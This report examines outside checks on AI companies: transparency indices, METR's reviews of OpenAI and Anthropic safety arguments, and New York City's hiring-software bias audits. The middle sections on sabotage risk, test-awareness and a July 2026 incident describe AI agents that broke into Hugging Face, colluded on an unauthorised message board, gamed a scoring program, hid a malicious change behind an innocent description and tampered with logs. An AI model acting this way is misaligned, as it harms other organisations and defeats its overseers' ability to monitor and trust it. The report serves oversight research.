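Showing change takes more than one round of scoring, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index has repeated its measurements. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced 100 indicators of what companies disclose about how they build foundation models (large, general-purpose models on which people build other products), what the models can do, and how people use them. The index doesn't measure whether companies keep any particular set of promises. Its method also changed between editions, so later editions are imperfect re-audits.

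| Edition | Companies scored | Average score out of 100 | Who compiled the evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | The index team | Original 100 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | The companies | Same 100 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | The companies for 7, the index team for 6 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that transparency declined after 2024. Part of the fall in the average score would have happened even if no company had changed its behaviour, because the team deliberately made some indicators stricter and added companies that scored poorly, such as xAI, which got 14 points. Fewer companies also compiled their own evidence, and those that do usually score higher.

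The six companies that appear in all three editions each scored lower in 2025 than in 2024, but their 2025 average (43) was still above their 2023 average (36). From 2023 to 2025, AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 66 and Amazon from 12 to 39, while Meta fell from 54 to 31 and OpenAI from 48 to 35.

Disclosures that companies stopped making are better evidence of a decline, because they do not depend on the scoring. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but disclosed no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 and withheld it in 2025.

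The index also provides unusually clear evidence that outside scoring can change what companies publish. In 2024, the team asked companies to submit reports covering all 100 indicators, and each company made new information public on about 17 of them on average. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their flagship models. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information accounted for roughly half of their points.

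Something similar happened with model weights in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that 8 of 13 companies disclosed measures against theft, and they attribute the improvement on the White House study partly to companies that published new information for the index. The two studies covered different companies and used different criteria, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, this suggests that some of the earlier zeros reflected silence. (Two researchers, Klyman and Bommasani, worked on both studies.)

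Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024, but only 7 of the 23 that the team contacted did so in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. The team then showed draft scores to all 13 companies it was grading, including those that had not submitted a report, and scores rose by about 10 points on average after this stage. Scores based only on the graders' own searches are therefore probably too low.

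### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades a wider range of practices. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators. It draws on public documents, tests of the companies' models, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts assigned the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

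The index covers more than the White House study but is harder to check. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so a reader can examine the evidence but cannot retrace how the panel arrived at a C+. Some indicators also measure things the companies never promised, such as answering the institute's survey or endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

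In the institute's announcement of the previous edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) called it "a win for transparency" that five companies had answered the survey. Five also answered in 2026, but xAI was no longer among them. xAI also fell from fourth place to seventh, and the published grades don't show how much its failure to answer contributed to the drop.

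The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. These changes also make adherence harder to grade, because a company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first. To notice this, graders have to keep the old versions and compare them.

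Graders can rank the same companies differently because they measure different things. The institute's panel placed Google DeepMind well above Meta, but Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. Meta's framework contains firmer commitments than Google DeepMind's on some points, while the panel also considered research, tests and conduct outside the frameworks.

### Disclosure and safety

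Critics can object that all these scores reward companies for publishing information rather than for being safe. Suppose Fernhill publishes a careful test in which its program misses 8 per cent of urgent messages, while a competitor whose program misses 1 per cent publishes nothing. Fernhill would score higher on an indicator for publishing test results.

The scores partly support this objection. OpenAI got 83 per cent in the White House study but only 35 out of 100 in the 2025 transparency index. IBM got 53 per cent in the White House study, with no points for red-teaming or protecting weights, but 95 in the index, the highest score in the index's history. The index includes many questions about training data, energy use and costs, which have little to do with whether a company guards its models well. IBM also copied the format of the index's sample answers in almost every disclosure, which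 makes its answers easy to compare but also shows how closely a company can fit its documents to a test.

Wang and colleagues defend scoring companies on what they publish because the companies made their promises in public, have spoken in favour of transparency, and control what they disclose. They accept that too much detail could help someone steal model weights, but every indicator on protecting weights was met by at least one company, so they argue that others could probably disclose more without harm. Wan and colleagues add that Anthropic and Google, which cite security when they withhold other information, both disclosed enough about preventing theft to earn the point for it. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders need frameworks to hold companies to account, so a vague framework is a failure even if the company is careful in private.

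There are good reasons to grade companies on disclosure, but the grade doesn't measure safety. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume the companies' official reports are truthful. A low score is a good reason to ask a company for evidence, but it doesn't justify accusing the company of breaking its commitments.

Disclosure has indirect value for safety because outsiders can only check promises they know about. The missing model card for Grok 4 counted against xAI because it had committed in writing to sharing its results. Checking a company that publishes little requires access to its staff and internal records, like the access that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had in its reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic.

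## METR's reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, tests what advanced AI models can do and judges whether they could contribute to a catastrophe. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given it unpublished drafts, internal data and conversations with staff, which reviewers who rely on public documents never see. METR gets this access under agreements that usually let the company check METR's text before publication. Its work with the two companies is therefore a good guide to what an outsider can learn when a company cooperates, and to the limits of that cooperation.

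### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI cannot recall such a model or add safeguards to copies that people already have. Before the release, its researchers therefore tested what an attacker could do with the model by training it to comply with harmful requests and to get better at biology and hacking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the retrained model did not reach "High" capability, a danger level in OpenAI's frontier safety framework.

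OpenAI asked METR to review the method behind this conclusion. A recommendation was in scope only if it would improve the tests or how OpenAI drew out the model's dangerous abilities, related to catastrophic risk, and was something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed.

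The reviewers read an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier model that OpenAI had tried the method on. They also met the researchers to ask questions. OpenAI had not yet finished the experiments on gpt-oss, so the reviewers' advice could still affect them.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which the model must find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's o3 model was already close to the "High" level and had beaten human experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. A flaw in that test could therefore have made a dangerous model look safe. METR asked OpenAI to check the test's reliability and to train the model on similar material, as a determined attacker might. OpenAI did both, and also built a new test from 52 laboratory procedures that scientists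 had written out for the purpose, so the model could not have seen the answers online.

OpenAI reportedly adopted about half of METR's recommendations, but the exact number is unclear. METR writes that OpenAI reported adopting 9 of the 17, but METR's own breakdown by category adds up to 8. OpenAI gives only a combined figure for three outside reviewers. It reports receiving 22 recommendations and acting on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had labelled urgent.

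OpenAI also explained why it rejected the other three urgent recommendations, without naming who had made them. The first was to let the model attempt every test several times and keep the best result. OpenAI had partly tried this and expected it to add little. The second was to stop using ProtocolQA to decide whether a model had reached the danger level. OpenAI said the test was imperfect but measured something its other tests missed. The third was to compare the model with closed models in a way that accounted for their refusals. OpenAI thought this would be uninformative because its closed models already answered the harmless stand-in questions in the tests.

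The most serious gap was in the criteria for classifying a model as "High". METR asked what results would lead to that classification, and OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgment. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them. METR could therefore say that the tests had improved, but not whether OpenAI had applied a fixed standard to the results.

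A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR reports that its conclusions did not change, but it made one material edit. It had compared OpenAI's published paper with the earlier draft to show how the company responded to the question about thresholds. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because drafts are confidential. The removal weakens the account, because comparing drafts is one of the best ways to show that a review changed anything.

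Even so, the documentation is unusually good. It links a specific recommendation to new training data and a new test. But all the documented changes were to OpenAI's tests and how it reported them. Neither account shows that the review altered the model or the decision to release it.

### Anthropic's case that its models are safe

Anthropic gave METR a broader task in the same year. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning that a model might act on its own, against its developers' wishes, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. For example, it might weaken safety research or tamper with the data used to train its successors. They relied mainly on three claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at long and complex tasks, it could not reliably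 hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

The reviewers worked on this argument for about ten weeks. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), they received the full report without redactions, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, samples of data from earlier safety tests, and evidence Anthropic had used to decide that the model was below one of the company's capability thresholds. METR also sent Anthropic a list of ten assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide its abilities.

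Because these answers came from Anthropic, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, who did not substantially contradict the answers. One interview is weak evidence, because even if one in five of the relevant employees knew of a problem, a randomly chosen employee would have an 80 per cent chance of being unaware of it. The interviewee was also a volunteer, not someone chosen at random.

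METR achieved more with its follow-up questions. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic relied partly on reading that reasoning to catch bad behaviour. If training penalises a model for writing down a bad intention, the model may learn to leave the intention out of its reasoning and act on it anyway. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later published information about the problem for three models.

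This is good evidence that the review corrected a factual error. METR also advised Anthropic to avoid such pressure in future and found it promising that the company had suggested steps toward doing so. METR did not report seeing a training record, which would be stronger evidence of change than a suggestion.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low but disagreed with parts of Anthropic's argument. It thought a model could act on bad goals "instinctively", without reasoning about them in writing, particularly after the kind of training pressure Anthropic had found. It also thought Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data. These tasks might not be very complex if the company took few precautions.

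METR also disagreed with Anthropic about a problem that affects almost every test of an AI model. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic had argued that this did not seriously distort its results, partly because Opus 4 could not hide complex reasoning. METR replied that recognising a test may be simple enough for a model to do without any written reasoning. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and repeating the test does not help. METR suggested measuring directly how well models can tell tests from real use.

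An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 and 9. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original issues by then, but some of those in the published version were new, so the difference between the counts is not the number it resolved. METR still accepted the main conclusion, largely because Opus 4 was not very capable, a reason that weakens as models improve.

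Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on Anthropic's redactions. METR judged them small and reasonable, and identified the only ones that mattered to its assessment. This helps readers who cannot see the redacted text and would otherwise have to guess whether it contains bad news. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication and changed nothing. But METR had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust, could not verify the company's estimates of the computing power used for the models, and acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

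### Later reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic made these reviews a regular practice in 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR published one review of the February 11 version and another of a revised version it received on March 3, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can therefore check what changed, which they couldn't do in the gpt-oss case because OpenAI's drafts were confidential. In May, METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review, this time of Anthropic's argument about the risk that its models would automate AI research.

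METR's access varied a good deal between reviews. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less information for their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call the review relatively lightweight because it drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it did neither. The terms predated Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators much deeper access.

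METR got far more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on the same work, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is more consequential than those of 2025 because it concerns whether the models should have triggered a warning. Anthropic had also recently changed its threshold for automated AI research, according to the list of safety policy revisions in its *Risk Report* (2026).

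The deeper access came with limits on what METR could publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on a difficult question without being able to retrace its reasoning.

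METR has also begun to assess companies without starting from an argument the company wrote. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of AI agents operating outside their developers' control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. By choosing the questions itself, METR avoids one weakness of a review, in which the company decides which arguments the reviewer reads.

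### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let outsiders examine what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found during six days at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked on the investigation under contract to METR.

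The investigation was originally planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to look at more data and run more experiments, because limitations in the first data had affected early versions of the report. The return visits improved the investigation, but they also show how much investigators depend on the company for complete records, since they may not realise that data is missing if they have never seen it.

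The investigators could not have read all the transcripts in six days, so they used AI models to read most of them. OpenAI covered the cost, which the investigators estimated at about $400,000 at OpenAI's normal prices. They relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description. The AI that summarised the transcript did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI to check the summary, it suggested that the summary might have been too harsh. The investigators found no evidence that either AI had lied or played down the behaviour on purpose.

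An unintentionally misleading summary does as much damage as a deliberately misleading one. The usual remedy is to have people check a random sample of the summaries against the transcripts. It would also help to have a model from a different company review the transcripts, because it would be less likely to miss the same things as the first model.

The agents' behaviour is fairly well established. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the main findings. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the hacking test OpenAI had set them. They then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face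 Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents coordinated. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and declined to join.

The agents' reasons are harder to establish. In their written reasoning, they mostly seemed concerned with their test scores and only rarely with hiding from people. This is useful evidence, but written reasoning can be incomplete, as METR had pointed out to Anthropic a year earlier.

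The investigators could say least about the underlying cause. They estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs in the hacking test were impossible to break into in the intended way. Impossible tasks may well encourage cheating. To find out, someone would have to run the same model on the test without those tasks and see whether the cheating stopped. But OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so the investigators could not query it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

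OpenAI also set the boundaries of the investigation. It defined the incident as running from July 7 to 13, although Wijk and colleagues say their report covers June 26 to July 13. Critics complained that related activity continued after the cut-off, and that the agreed questions left out how the behaviour arose and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also redact the report. The investigators state that, apart from the cases they mention, it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

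OpenAI's actions are only weak evidence of the report's influence. The report cannot have caused OpenAI to shut down the main model, because OpenAI announced the shutdown in July, a month before the report appeared. OpenAI also wrote about a temporary slowdown and about monitoring more of its agents' reasoning. The report may have contributed to these measures, but OpenAI had strong reasons to take them anyway, because its agents had just broken into another company's systems.

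The Decoder reports that METR called for fuller, independent inquiries that could trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. METR accepted that such inquiries could take weeks or months and suggested that a quicker, narrower one could establish the basic facts first.

### Levels of assurance

The Frontier Model Forum classifies outside assessments by purpose. An assessor can confirm what a company has done, test the model by different methods, or add expertise that the company lacks. To confirm a company's work, an assessor can repeat its tests, review their design (a methodology review), or examine the whole argument from evidence to conclusion (a holistic review). METR's gpt-oss review was a methodology review, and its first Anthropic review comes closest to a holistic review. A methodology review can miss mistakes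 in how the company ran a well-designed test, and a holistic review depends on documents that may describe how safeguards should work rather than how they actually work.

In the Forum's view, outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety work. AI companies fund and run the Forum and have an interest in this position, but the Anthropic review supports it. METR knew which question to ask about training pressure, and only Anthropic's staff could search the training records for the answer. The review also shows why internal work isn't enough, because Anthropic gave the wrong answer until METR asked again.

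Brundage and colleagues classify audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence each audit justifies. The levels range from a short check of one system to continuous verification of a whole company.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Problems it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal information, the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policies and documents |
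| 2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some access to the model's inner workings, logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas checked |
| 3 (high) | Several years | All models, training data and relevant records, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large training runs that the company has not disclosed |
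| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

The important difference between levels 1 and 2 is that level 2 auditors don't take most of the company's statements at face value, and instead base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. Levels 3 and 4 do not yet exist in practice. In January 2026 the researchers thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, given enough investment.

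Brundage and colleagues, whose many coauthors include three METR employees, class METR's first review of Anthropic as one of the earliest level 1 audits. The classification seems right. The full safety argument and the staff interview would fit level 2, but a single interview and a list of unverified answers would not. The paper also mentions the gpt-oss review but doesn't assign it a level. By the paper's description, that review falls somewhat short of level 1, because METR studied OpenAI's methods but did not test the model as part of the review.

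Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, about $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. The AI bill for the Hugging Face investigation alone would have covered a level 1 audit at the low end of that range. If incidents keep growing in scale, the cost of reading the evidence may limit investigators more than lack of permission to see it.

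A higher audit level also reduces the risk of an abstraction error, in which a correct finding about one part misleads readers about the whole. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the main model involved was one that OpenAI used internally. If an auditor had spent June 2026 testing OpenAI's public models and found them well controlled, the finding could have been correct, but anyone who took it as a verdict on OpenAI would have been proved wrong in July. A level 1 audit cannot rule out this kind of error because it covers only one system.

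### Checking whether a company follows its own rules

None of this work by METR mainly assessed whether a company had followed its frontier safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate review for that purpose and describes three designs for it.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
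| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in the relevant fields |
| Evidence | Public documents, organisation charts, board minutes | Also process documents and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
| Criteria | The framework's own wording | A short list of specific controls | A full list of specific controls |
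| Published | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company falls short | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist design would provide little assurance. A reviewer who reads board minutes can learn that the directors discussed a safety test but not whether anyone ran it, and the public would learn only that a review had happened. The second design achieves much more for the effort involved because it sets specific criteria and gives the company a reason to fix what the reviewer finds.

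The researchers illustrate the criteria with a commitment to keep a model's safety case accurate after release. A safety case is the written argument that the model is safe. Because this commitment is hard to check on its own, they turn it into five controls that can be checked with yes-or-no questions, such as whether two named people monitor the safety case and whether staff review the main threats every quarter. The reviewer can then test a random selection of such controls. A company could have all five in place and still have an inaccurate safety case, so choosing the right controls matters as much as checking them.

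A compliance review and a review of a risk report can reach opposite conclusions about the same company. Suppose Fernhill's policy is to test every new version of its program, and it also publishes a report arguing that missed messages rarely harm patients because a nurse rereads everything each evening. A compliance reviewer would look for a test result from before each release. A reviewer of the risk report would check how many of the missed messages the nurses catch. If Fernhill had tested every release but its nurses were too busy to reread anything, it would do well in the compliance review and badly in the other. The results could be reversed if the nurses were careful but one release had skipped its test.

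Anthropic's early warning threshold shows the same difference. METR could agree that the risk was low whether or not the models had crossed the threshold. A compliance reviewer would need to know whether they had crossed it if the framework attached duties to crossing, because a company that wrongly believes it is below a threshold will not carry out those duties. METR's first review of Anthropic covered compliance only briefly. Anthropic told METR that it had received no internal reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage, and METR reported this but had no way to check it.

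METR would not be an obvious choice to do a compliance review alone. Homewood and colleagues, one of whom works at METR, rate AI evaluation organisations highly for knowledge of AI but poorly for experience of compliance work, and rate the big accounting firms the other way round, so their second design pairs the two. They also warn that employees may keep quiet in interviews because they fear retaliation, worry about their confidentiality agreements or would lose money if a release were late. Private interviews and whistleblower protection can help, but METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that finding enough people to talk to takes time.

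Companies also have a legitimate concern about security. A reviewer who has seen how a company protects its model weights is an attractive target for thieves, and Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents linked to third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest tracking which files reviewers open and dividing sensitive material among the reviewers, as other industries do.

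The greatest obstacle may be the wording of the frameworks. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for instance, stated that the company "may" seek outside expert advice before its final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. No reviewer could find a breach of that clause, however much access they had, because Anthropic would comply with it whether or not it consulted anyone. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such clauses with conditions under which the company must seek advice.

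## New York City's required bias audits of hiring software

Companies could decline every review described so far, or limit it by publishing less. New York City instead made audits mandatory for certain hiring software. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use this software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

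Local Law 144 is mandatory, but it sets no pass mark, and nobody issues a certificate under it. An employer whose software advances men at twice the rate of women complies with this law as long as it has had the audit, published the numbers and notified candidates. This makes the law a good test of what measuring and publishing achieve by themselves. According to Wright and colleagues' reconstruction of the reasoning behind the law, job seekers would use the published results to decide where to apply, which would give employers and software vendors a reason to make their tools fairer.

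### Duties and penalties

New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Before using such a tool, they must have it audited for bias and post a summary of the results on their website, along with the date they started using the tool. At least ten business days before using it, they must also tell candidates who live in the city that they will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses.

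The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. A candidate who objects to the software may therefore have to apply elsewhere.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. Under its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an auditor cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also cannot work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. This is a reasonable test of independence, but nobody tests auditors' competence. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), auditors do not need the agency's approval, and it keeps no list of approved auditors.

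The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, as does each failure to notify a candidate. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, though they find it unclear whether violations are also counted per tool, applicant or job posting. Only employers can be fined. Vendors may commission audits of their own products and share the results with customers, but they are not required to.

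### Who decides whether a tool is covered

In practice, the employer decides whether a tool is covered, because coverage depends on how the employer uses the tool's output. DCWP's rules apply only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, such as a recruiter's judgment.

Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring résumés. The first counts the score as 40 per cent of its decision, and an interview and a work sample as 30 per cent each. The law requires an audit because the score outweighs each of the other criteria. The second counts the score and the interview as 35 per cent each and the work sample as 30 per cent. It needs no audit because the score doesn't outweigh the interview, although the program may reject the same people for both employers.

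An employer can also leave the law's scope without changing the software, by changing how much weight it gives the software's output or by describing its hiring process differently. It does not have to report its decision that the law doesn't apply to anyone, and Wright and colleagues note that the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in a Local Law 144 audit is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants the tool advances, and divides it by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. The auditor does this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women.

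Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US federal guidelines on discrimination, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. Such a ratio is a reason to investigate, not a legal definition of discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt this threshold or any other. DCWP tells employers that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, though they must still obey other laws against discrimination.

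Some tools give applicants scores and leave the employer to decide who advances. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This is easy to calculate but can miss a large bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate.

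### How pooled data can hide a disparity

An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Pooling helps when a small employer has too few applicants for a meaningful calculation, but it can also hide a problem at one employer.

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Other employers | 270 of 900 (30%) | 270 of 900 (30%) | 1.00 |
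| All employers pooled | 320 of 1,000 (32%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 0.94 |

Employer A's own ratio is far below four-fifths, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. The pooled ratio looks harmless because Employer A supplied only a tenth of the data.

Employer A could lawfully publish the 0.94. Under DCWP's rules, an employer that has already used a tool may rely on pooled data if it gave the auditor its own records "for use and consideration". One that has never used the tool may rely on other employers' data without contributing any. In one of the agency's examples, even an employer with three years of statistically significant records may choose a pooled audit. The employers in the pool don't need to be hiring for similar jobs.

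A reader of Employer A's website would be unlikely to notice this, because the published summary must explain where the data came from, but the rules don't require it to break the results down by employer.

Pooling can also create a disparity that does not exist at any single employer. Suppose a hospital advances 60 per cent of its 800 male and 200 female applicants, while a bank advances 20 per cent of its 200 male and 800 female applicants. Each employer advances men and women at the same rate, but together they advance 520 of 1,000 men and 280 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.54. An auditor could avoid both errors by reporting each employer's figures next to the pooled ones wherever the numbers are large enough.

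### What the ratio leaves out

The required calculations do not measure validity, or whether the tool picks people who would do the job well. Given enough applicants, a program that chose among them at random would have impact ratios close to 1.00, but it would not help the employer find better workers.

The required audits also omit age and disability, so a good result in a Local Law 144 audit would not bear on the age discrimination claims against Workday. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research that attributes these omissions partly to industry lobbying while the city was writing its rules.

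The ratio is unstable for small groups. In one of DCWP's worked examples, the lowest ratio is 0.33, for Asian women, but only 12 Asian women applied, and 3 of them scored above the median. If one more had scored above the median, the ratio would have been 0.44. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This avoids some meaningless figures, but it often leaves Native American and Pacific Islander applicants without a ratio.

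Many applicants also decline to state their race or sex, and the auditor has to leave them out of the calculation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection forbids auditors to infer the missing information from names or anything else. The audit summary doesn't have to report anything about these applicants except their number.

That number can matter a great deal. In another of the agency's examples, a tool advances 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84, and the auditor leaves out 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.51. If it advanced them all, Black applicants would have the highest selection rate, with a ratio of 1.00, and the ratio for white applicants would fall from 1.00 to 0.79. Neither extreme is likely, but the reported 0.84 is much less certain than it looks.

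Some auditors share these concerns. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe building software at the auditing firm Eticas.ai to automate the required tests. They treat the tests as a minimum that other cities and states could improve on in several areas, including data requirements, coverage of demographic groups and the impact ratio itself.

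### Why a missing audit proves little

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues tried to measure how many employers were complying. They had 155 students pose as job seekers and look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices from 13 (3 per cent).

These rates are low for a city where many large employers use hiring software, but the other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such software, or may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Some may have posted the report where the students did not find it, or sent the notice by email. Others may never have heard of the law, may have used a tool while still looking for an auditor, or may have kept an audit private. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart from outside, a problem Wright and colleagues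 call "null compliance", so they cannot say how many of these employers were in breach.

The same uncertainty affects the results that employers publish. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the reports in the *Null Compliance* study contained 386 impact ratios, and 96 per cent were above 0.80. Most hiring tools may treat groups fairly evenly, but an employer with a bad ratio also has a strong reason not to publish it, because a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain why nearly all the published ratios look good.

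### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The work took six researchers hundreds of hours, mainly because the city keeps no central collection and employers post their audits in different places and formats. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. The reports covered about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies.

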